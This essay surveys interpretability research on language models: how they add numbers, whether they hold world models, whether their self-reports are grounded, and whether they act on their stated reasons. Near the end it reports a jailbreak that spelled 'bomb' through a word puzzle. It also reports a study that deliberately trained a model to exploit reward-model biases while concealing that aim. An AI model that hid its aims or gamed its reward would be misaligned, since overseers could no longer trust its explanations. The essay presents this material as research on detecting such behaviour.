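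To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activation in GPT-J with the one their formula predicts. This restored the correct answer nearly as well as the real activation did, scoring 7.21 against 8.34 on their scale. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not, so the result passed the kind of control that Eftekharizadeh's results failed. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two angles into one. GPT-J also got only 80.5% of two-digit sums right, and Pythia 77.2%, while Llama got 98.0%.

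The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to one position on the circle of ten therefore responds to numbers with a particular last digit, and a neuron that responds to an arc of the largest circle therefore responds to a range of numbers. Claude's two paths fit this picture fairly well, although some of its features, such as those for numbers that begin with particular digits, do not. The real disagreement is over whether one rule combines any two positions or many separate rules each handle some of the cases, and neither study isolated that step.

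Later work suggests that the answer varies between models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the two accounts by following addition through the layers of Llama 3 8B. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that circular representations of numbers are widespread, but that models trained only on addition don't always learn them. A model that must split long numbers into several tokens has to solve modular sums, and it develops circular representations. When each number fits in one token, several strategies work, and which one the model learns depends partly on chance. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It also describes research that found that mistakes in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a boundary. A model that added this way would be closer to the truth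 if it said it had carried the 1.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the heuristics depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that mattered for all three formats. When Llama 3 8B solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

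They conclude that the model has one arithmetic circuit which sometimes fails to activate properly. That is plausible, but the copied activations came from a run on the same problem, and mostly from layers where a probe could already read the answer. Copying them may therefore have supplied the finished answer rather than repaired the calculation. Llama 3 8B solved 96.9% of a set of multiplications when they were written as code, 75.4% when they were written as symbols and 65.3% when they were written as word problems. Even if one circuit does the multiplying, the model doesn't reliably activate it for every way of writing the problem.

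### A diagnosis the prompt didn't name

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a simple medical case. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model chose visual disturbances. This was sensible because the findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision.

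Features that respond to the word "preeclampsia" and to discussions of the condition were active, although the word was not in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. These features activated features for other signs of the condition, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine, the model's two likely answers. Weaker evidence pointed to a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

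The model then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. Unlike its explanation of 36 + 59, that explanation named something that had helped produce the answer. But the graph doesn't show that the model represents how preeclampsia damages blood vessels or why that affects vision. It might have learned only that certain findings go with the condition and that the condition goes with certain symptoms. Using those links is still better than matching a phrase, because the model reaches its answer through the right diagnosis.

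Lindsey and colleagues warn that this was a textbook case and that the model seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some of them less clinically sound. In another case, a man had become breathless over the past month and had swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and gave as one reason that it could indicate a life-threatening heart condition. The man's symptoms contributed only weakly to the features for such a condition, and the researchers could not tell whether the danger had influenced the answer, though the written explanation was as fluent as in the first case.

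### From board games to orbits

A *world model* is an internal representation of how a situation works that a system can use for more than one purpose. Early evidence for world models came from Othello-GPT, the network whose internal representation of the board researchers could read and edit. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that found a bag of heuristics in such a network instead of a coherent model of the game. The paper also reports its own test of what a network carries over to a new task.

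Researchers trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games. Afterward, 99.9% of its preferred moves were legal. They then retrained copies of it on small invented tasks in which the correct output depended only on the current board. A network that relies on the board should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same board, and should be able to treat different boards differently. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. It was especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves. This suggests that it had learned mainly what it needed to choose a move.

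However, the network had learned something about the board from the games. When Vafa and colleagues retrained it to predict which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that hadn't first been trained on games. The editing experiments show that such a network uses a board to choose moves, but judging by these results, it doesn't always use the board when it learns another task.

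Their main experiment was about planets. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law of gravitation explains these orbits:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

The force *F* depends on the two masses and falls to a quarter when the distance *r* doubles (*G* is a constant). The researchers retrained the transformer to predict this force. They expected a network that had discovered Newton's law to need few examples. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly.

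The researchers then retrained the model on thousands of other solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true positions, velocities and masses, the same program recovered Newton's law every time, so the search itself worked.

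Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on ordinary coordinates, with some noise added so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use, then probed its activations:

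| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the orbit | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued it, which resembles the astronomer Johannes Kepler's description of orbits. With only two, it seemed to calculate the path from the gravitational force, as Newton did. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so judging by accuracy would have favoured the less fundamental method. But an ellipse is also a compact rule that covers endless cases, so failing to find Newton's law in a network doesn't show that it has only shortcuts.

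The evidence for the Newtonian network is weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. For short time steps, a planet's acceleration is approximately:

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) ÷ (time step)²

In these simulations, the force is proportional to the acceleration. A network that holds the two positions it was given and its prediction of the next one therefore contains the approximate direction and size of the force, even if it never uses a force to make the prediction. Liu and colleagues didn't intervene on the force to see whether the predicted path changed.

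Vafa and colleagues also tested three large reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were. Newton's law implies that the force times the squared distance stays the same throughout the orbit. In the example they print, the squared distance at one position is about 728.3 and the outcome is 0.00002908, which gives a product of 0.02118. At the last position the squared distance is about 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.02118 ÷ 656.5, or about 0.0000323.

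Most of the models' predictions over five solar systems were poor. These models could surely have stated Newton's law, so their failure resembles the gap Mancoridis and colleagues found between defining a concept and using it. But the models first had to guess that the outcomes were forces, and a physicist might miss that too. The models are also old now, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones.

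### When do shortcuts add up?

Heuristics might amount to understanding if they cover a subject well and work together, just as someone can understand a city by knowing many overlapping routes through it without having seen a map. The way Claude adds numbers supports this view. It combines an estimate with a memorised table, which works better than either alone, and it uses parts of this method in astronomy tables and citations. The opposing view is that heuristics leave gaps where training examples were scarce. Llama's trouble with word problems and the five formulas for gravity support that view.

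Beckmann and Queloz expect understanding to help in new circumstances, as defenders of an ability-based account do, so both sides should care about how models perform when conditions change. Here are three tests that would help distinguish a narrow method from a more general one:

| Test | Result expected from a narrow method | Result expected from a general method |
|---|---|---|
| Add 36 and 57 in base eight, without written steps | 93, or another number ending in 3 | 115 |
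| Give a planet a sudden push partway through its orbit | The predictions keep following the old ellipse for a while | The predictions are right once two positions after the push are available |
| Describe a pregnant patient with normal blood pressure and pain after fatty meals | Preeclampsia features still dominate | Gallbladder features dominate |

In base eight, each digit is worth eight times as much as the one to its right, so 36 and 57 are 30 and 47 in ordinary notation. Their sum, 77, is written 115 in base eight. The usual table for last digits would give 3, because 6 + 7 is 13. A single failure would be weak evidence that a model doesn't understand addition, since many people who do couldn't solve this in their heads. The kind of mistake would be more informative. An answer that is off by one at a carry suggests a general method with some noise. An answer that is right in ordinary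 notation suggests that the model used the familiar base-ten table instead.

Success would need checking too, because the model might have a separate set of shortcuts for base eight. Researchers could change the model's internal representation of the base from eight to nine and see whether its answer to the same problem changes from 115 to 104, the correct answer in base nine. If the same edit correctly changed the answers to many different sums, including sums unlike any in training, that would be strong evidence that the model has more than a collection of separate rules.

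## Whether models can report their own computation

Researchers have little reason to trust a model's explanation of how it got 115, because Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried a 1 when it hadn't. But one false report doesn't show that models have no access to what they compute, just as people who invent reasons for choosing a face can still know a good deal about their own minds. Researchers disagree about whether models have any such access, partly because they disagree about what would count as having it.

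### What a grounded self-report requires

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that Anthropic first published in 2025, sets four conditions for saying that a model is aware of one of its own states:

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | Claude says that it carried the 1 |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different report | A model says that it is a transformer because its training taught it to say so |
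| Internality | The state affects the report from inside, not through text the model has already written | A model reads back its own sentences about the sea and concludes that it is thinking about the sea |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before naming it | A model begins "I am thinking about" and ends with whichever word its state favours |

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's explanation mainly needs the first two conditions. Internality matters because a careful reader of the model's text could work out everything in a report that fails it. The fourth condition requires more than reliability, since a fuel gauge can give a true reading that depends on the fuel without having a thought about fuel.

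In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think that introspection in the strong sense requires something like the fourth condition. They also require *privileged access*, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. A report can therefore be grounded without being introspective in their sense, and some of the dispute comes from confusing the two.

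### Injecting a concept

To test for grounding, researchers need to know what state a model is in. Lindsey solved this problem by putting the state there, a method called *concept injection*. It works like this for the word "dust":

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about dust" and record the activation just before it answers. Subtract the average activation for the same request about other words, which leaves a direction that stands for dust.
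2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the answer, add the direction to the activations at one layer: new activation = old activation + strength × dust direction.
4. Count a success only if the model coherently reports a thought, does so before using the word, and identifies the thought as being about dust.

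Lindsey tried this with 50 random words on nine Claude models that are now old. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Its reports of an injected thought were therefore good evidence of an injection, but its denials were only weak evidence that there had been none.

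The model failed in different ways depending on the strength of the injection. It often didn't notice weak injections. Strong ones dominated its answer. When "vegetables" was injected, for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At intermediate strengths, it sometimes denied detecting anything even though the injected concept appeared in its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote that it detected no thought and that the ocean remained calm.

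The injections did not make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias toward "yes". A second check rules out the possibility that the model claimed to detect a thought only as a way to mention the injected word. Its success rate was still 18% when the prompt invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model did much worse when the prompt did not explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that test, 2 out of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

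In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, it often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, contrary to Sarkar's claim that models have no record of their earlier processing.

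### Something unusual

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injected concept was the only unusual thing. A model that detected only that something was unusual would do as well as one that detected a change to its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. They used open models because nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's activations.

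Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also reported injected thoughts on many trials where only the prompt had changed. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell these trials from those with real injections. Llama tended to answer that someone had changed its activations, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

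This is a serious problem for the claim that these models detect interference with their activations. It is less serious for the claim that their reports are grounded, because a prompt about an obsession changes the activations too. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

A general sense that something is odd also wouldn't explain how Opus 4.1 named the right concept, but a second simple mechanism might. The injection makes the word "dust" more likely, so once the oddness has led the model to write that it detects a thought about something, it would naturally finish the sentence with "dust". Together, the two mechanisms would meet the first three of Lindsey's conditions but not the fourth, which Lindsey acknowledges the experiments do not directly establish. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose work Singh and colleagues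 cite, argue that models detect the anomaly but can't identify the concept, so the naming may not carry over to other models.

### The Jacobian lens

In concept injection, researchers choose which states to test. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the states that a model can already put into words.

Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures what happens when an activation changes very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activations, both at the same position and at later ones. A *Jacobian* is a table of the rates at which each number in the result changes with each number in the starting point. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 texts and averaged them for each layer:

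J = average of (change in a final-layer activation ÷ small change in an activation at this layer)

They could then translate any activation *h* at that layer into scores for words:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

*W* is the table the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

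The method does more than predict the next word because it averages each direction's effect across texts. Suppose moving an activation by 0.01 in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.05 in one text, 0.03 in another and 0.01 in a third. The average is 0.03, or 3 per unit of movement. A direction that leads to "spider" in only one of the texts gets a lower average, so the method favors directions that make the model more likely to say the word across many contexts.

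Each token has its own direction at each layer, and only about 25 directions are noticeably active at a time. The *J-space* is the set of states that can be formed by adding together a small number of these directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations and holds meaningful content mainly in the middle layers.

### Soccer, spiders and France

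In the simplest test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby". This result is not very surprising, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on what the model says.

A more informative test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swapping the animals worked best at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, so the effect probably didn't come from traces of the number 8 in the spider direction. The model seems to have used the animal to find the number. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swaps produced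 the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The same swap could also change the answers to several questions. When "China" replaced "France", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them there in a form that the lens misses.

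The researchers also needed to show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They obtained directions for concepts without using the lens, split each one into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped the parts separately:

| What they measured | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new item is among the model's five likeliest reports | 59% | 5% | 0% |
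| The new answer to a two-step question comes first | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation in the first experiment and roughly 10% to 15% in the second. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little effect on what it can report about that concept.

### What runs without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero with the heaviest removal, and it summarised texts worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the text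 held the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

A more precise experiment used passages in Spanish that never mentioned the language. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space and gave the model different tasks:

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
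| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed "Spanish" during all of these tasks, but the model used that representation only for the first three. Anyone who only read the J-space would have wrongly concluded that the model was also using it to continue the passage.

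Suppose someone asks the model why it continued in Spanish, and it replies that the passage was in Spanish. The reply is true, but the internal state that produced it is probably not the one that kept the model writing in Spanish. The experiment didn't combine the two tasks, but its results make it likely that, after the swap, the model would keep writing in Spanish and explain that the passage was in French.

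Another experiment found the same division for line length. The model could break lines in about the right place with no number in its J-space. When asked how long a line was, it brought the number into its J-space and answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke the line.

Models are therefore most likely to explain truthfully the steps whose results pass through the J-space. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. The model could report those results in order, but there is no evidence that it could report how it turned 4 and 17 into 21. Claude 3.5 Haiku got this kind of step wrong when it described its addition. Even when a model can report a result, it may not do so honestly.

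### What the invited critics made of it

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026), including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired it. According to this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a *global workspace* that makes it available to all of them. The paper reports a similar pattern of connections in Claude. In some parts of the network, J-space directions have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary directions do.

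In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache distinguish *global availability*, a system's ability to use a piece of information for many purposes, from *self-monitoring*, its ability to gather information about itself. They think the J-space provides global availability and shows early signs of self-monitoring. For example, the word "damn" appeared there after the model was told to suppress a thought and failed.

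Explaining an answer depends on self-monitoring. A model can have "spider" available to report without keeping any record that "spider" led it to 8. Dehaene and Naccache recommend testing whether the J-space represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. They also suggest that the false account of addition may reflect limited access, as in people, but say there is not yet enough evidence for this.

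In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two colleagues accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but they are not convinced that these form a single, unified stream, as a workspace would. The J-space could be a loose collection of accessible states, in which case finding one would reveal less about the others.

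They also point out that the lens depends on the model's vocabulary. It has a direction for "dog", but it may have none for "sheepdog" if the model splits that word into several tokens, and it may have separate directions for "dog" and "Dog". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and offer an extension for longer phrases. The limitation would matter to the doctor because many disease names take several tokens, so the model could be considering a diagnosis that is missing from the readout.

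Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain whether such models have subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. A third commentary, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes a replication of some of the findings on an open model.

### Could an outsider do as well?

If a model predicts its own answers better than another model does, it may be using information about its own internal states. But similarity can also make prediction easier, as it does for people who grew up together. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports that when Siyuan Song and colleagues tested models' judgements about language in 2025, similarity between models largely explained their apparent advantage in predicting themselves.

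A second paper by Song's group proposed a stricter standard, under which a self-report counts as introspective only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. The group applied this standard to a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

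The standard is a good test of whether a self-report adds anything to what outsiders can find out, but it is too strict as a test of whether the report is grounded. A shivering person who says she is cold is reporting a real state, even if everyone in the room can see it. However, when an outsider could describe the state just as accurately, the accuracy of a self-report is not enough to show that whoever makes it has access to that state.

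Singh and colleagues found outsiders of this kind in two earlier experiments. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples and asked it to sort new ones. The model did well, but some of the groups reflected meaning, such as whether a sentence described wrongdoing, so it could have sorted them by reading the sentences. When Singh and colleagues instead defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

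The other experiment asked models to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly they held a remembered fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B got 46% right. A simple classifier given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50%.

### Training models to describe themselves

Models might describe themselves better with practice. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what makes a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B active. The explainer received the direction as if it were a word in its prompt, and had to write a label such as "city names". The researchers then tested the explainers on features held out of training and on whole activations, a kind of input they had not trained on:

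| Explainer | Features: agreement with the reference label | Whole activations: accuracy of predictions from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

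(An AI judge gave the first set of scores, out of 100. The second set is 100 times the correlation between the activity that the description predicts and the actual activity.)

Li and colleagues present this as evidence of privileged access, and the model explained itself much better than Qwen explained it. But the model's predecessor explained it just as well, as Song's group would predict, since the two models presumably represent things in similar ways. The larger model was at a disadvantage partly because its activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needed a translation step. Training this step beforehand raised its score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

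The training therefore seems to have taught the models to put into words an internal code they already used. This is a kind of access that someone who saw only the model's text would lack, though it isn't exclusive to the model. Describing a direction that researchers supply is also different from identifying which directions the model has just used. The study trained models to predict the effects of changing their activations and of deleting parts of their input as well, and the self-explainers had an advantage there too.

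### Finding a shared cause

Since accuracy can't show where a report came from, Atkinson and colleagues compared the computation behind a model's reports with the computation behind its choices. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about five properties of something such as a washing machine:

value = sum of (weight × position of the property in its range, from 0 to 1)

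For example, a character might give noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 40. Ignoring the other three attributes, a machine at 0.2 for noise and 0.5 for capacity scores −20 + 20 = 0. One at 0.6 and 1.0 scores −60 + 40 = −20, so the model should choose the first. The weights were random, so general knowledge about washing machines did not help. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, which they never trained it to do.

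After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices fitted the hidden weights well (correlation 0.82), but the weights it reported correlated only weakly with those its choices implied (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had acquired its preferences long before it could report them. Over the same period, the preferences moved to earlier layers. The researchers speculate that the preferences had become available to mechanisms that put information into words.

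To test whether choosing and reporting had a shared cause, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the model, each for a new character. In each pair, one add-on started from the early version of the model and reported its preferences inaccurately, while the other started from the late version and reported them accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

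The researchers then switched on only the parts of the add-on that mattered most for one task and tested it on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This supports the idea that their choices and reports drew on the same stored preferences, and it is some of the best evidence so far that a model's report about itself can be grounded.

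The method can't reliably judge a single model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. All of the models that reported accurately started from the later version, so some other difference between the versions might explain part of the result. Five numerical weights are also much simpler than the reasons behind a diagnosis.

The result also doesn't give Singh and colleagues the evidence they want of a separate process that represents the model's states as its own. Atkinson and colleagues instead found reports that share a mechanism with the model's choices, which is more useful than a separate process would be for deciding whether to believe a report.

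### Better access or better guessing

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate self-knowledge from memorised explanations. The researchers ran a hint test on Qwen3-8B with multiple-choice questions, then trained the model to say whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. A penalty during training kept the model's ordinary answers close to those it gave before training.

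The answers changed somewhat anyway, so some of the training explanations went out of date. Suppose the model originally chose A with a hint and B without it. It was trained to explain that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If it chooses B either way after training, the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change its answer. When the old and new explanations differed, the model gave the one that matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that depended on whether the user told the story in the first person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role.

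A model that had only memorised its training explanations would have favoured the old ones, as the model did without the penalty. The effect remained when all the explanations came from Llama and matched Qwen's own only 53% of the time, though overall accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. It also extended to new behaviour. The researchers trained a model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, without giving it any explanations for those answers, and it correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint 90.5% of the time.

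They also copied activations from one question to another and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because both tasks begin with the same question, but the difference suggests that training with the penalty linked the explanation more closely to the computation behind the answer.

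This is more than better guessing about what models usually do, but it may not involve access to what happened on a particular occasion. The model could be working out afresh what it would say without the hint, much as a person might answer "Would you have bought it at full price?" by imagining the shop again. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model has metacognitive awareness. For questions about a known influence, a reliable simulation is as useful as access to what happened.

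Each model in the study learned about only one kind of influence, and the question always named it. The doctor could ask a model trained this way whether its diagnosis would change if she had not mentioned the disease she suspected. For now, though, it would be more reliable to test this by starting a new conversation without mentioning the disease.

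## Whether models act on the reasons they give for their conduct

Models also give reasons for what they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed, although it will write one for either product alone. If it explains that the mixture is poisonous, it may have refused for that reason. It may instead have reacted to the words "bleach" and "ammonia", which often appear together in warnings, or to something it doesn't mention, such as signs that someone is testing it.

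Changing the request can help separate the danger from the words. These variations are invented:

| Request | Is there a danger? | Are the familiar words there? | Model moved by the danger | Model moved by the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise cleaning with bleach and ammonia together | Yes | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Write a label warning people never to mix bleach and ammonia | No | Yes | Helps | Refuses |
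| Advertise mixing two cleaners that contain the same chemicals under technical names | Yes | No | Refuses | Helps |

A model that helped with the third request might only lack the chemistry, so testers should first check that it recognises the technical names.

A model's stated reason and a surface cue can also jointly affect what it does. The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude's addition gave the same model a word puzzle whose first letters spelled "bomb" and asked how to make one. The model assembled the word letter by letter, without first representing what it spelled, and began to answer. After one sentence it stopped, saying that detailed instructions "would be unethical and potentially illegal". On the attribution graph, features for harmful requests contributed to the refusal, but so did features for the start of a new sentence. Telling the model not to use punctuation made the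 trick somewhat more effective. The harmfulness of the request therefore contributed to the refusal, but the timing depended partly on the end of a sentence.

### In accordance with a reason, or from it

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, so he might well cheat a customer if it were profitable. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the difference lies in what causes the action. Someone can have a good reason to do something, yet do it for a different one.

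Davidson later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the fall, but he didn't let go for that reason. Similarly, an intervention might show that a representation of harm affected a model's conduct without showing that the model acted on a reason. For the model to have acted on a reason, the representation would also have to affect the conduct in a way that fits what it represents.

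People can also act on a reason they can't state. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, and so acts for a good reason even though he thinks he is doing wrong. A model that misreports why it refused a request might likewise have refused for a good reason.

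*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes, for AI, between *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence*, the ability to produce them "based on morally relevant considerations". The paper, by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, argues that testers need to assess competence to predict how models will behave and to decide how far the public should trust them. UAB, one co-author's university, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organs for transplant. A model might copy sensible decisions in ordinary cases but go wrong when a different consideration matters for an unusual patient.

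Competence is hard to test because moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and because people around the world disagree about morality. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests with confirmatory ones. The request for a warning label could serve as an adversarial test, since it checks whether the model is reacting to the wrong thing.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence differently, as the ability to act "in accordance with moral principles", which Kant's shopkeeper has. But the tests they want would be hard to pass by imitation. They criticise existing tests for highlighting the morally important features of a scenario in advance, looking at the verdict more than the reasoning, and not adequately testing whether a model notices that it needs more information. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in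 *Beyond Verdicts*, raise similar doubts about tests of models that give moral advice or make ethical decisions themselves.

### A model with a hidden aim

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to act on an aim it would not mention. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second model that scores its responses. Marks's team trained their model on invented documents about a study that had found biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that it had seen only in the documents, for example by ending poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. It seemed to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

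Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a feature in this model that stood for the biases. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements, set out as conversations with an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. When they removed the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which related to one of the biases. They then suppressed this feature and others related to it:

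| Request | Biased behaviour | Normal rate | Rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Name some top law schools | Tells the user to call the emergency services about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| Name some top law schools | Tells the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

One of the extra verses ended "Hope you enjoyed this poem too!" If the model had said it added the verse for the user's enjoyment, it would have left out an important cause.

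The suppression results matter more than the 100 active cases, because an aim that is always represented doesn't explain why the model did one thing and not another. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens also found "reward" and "bias" in Marks's model, even on neutral requests such as "What is 17 times 23?", where there was no bias to exploit.

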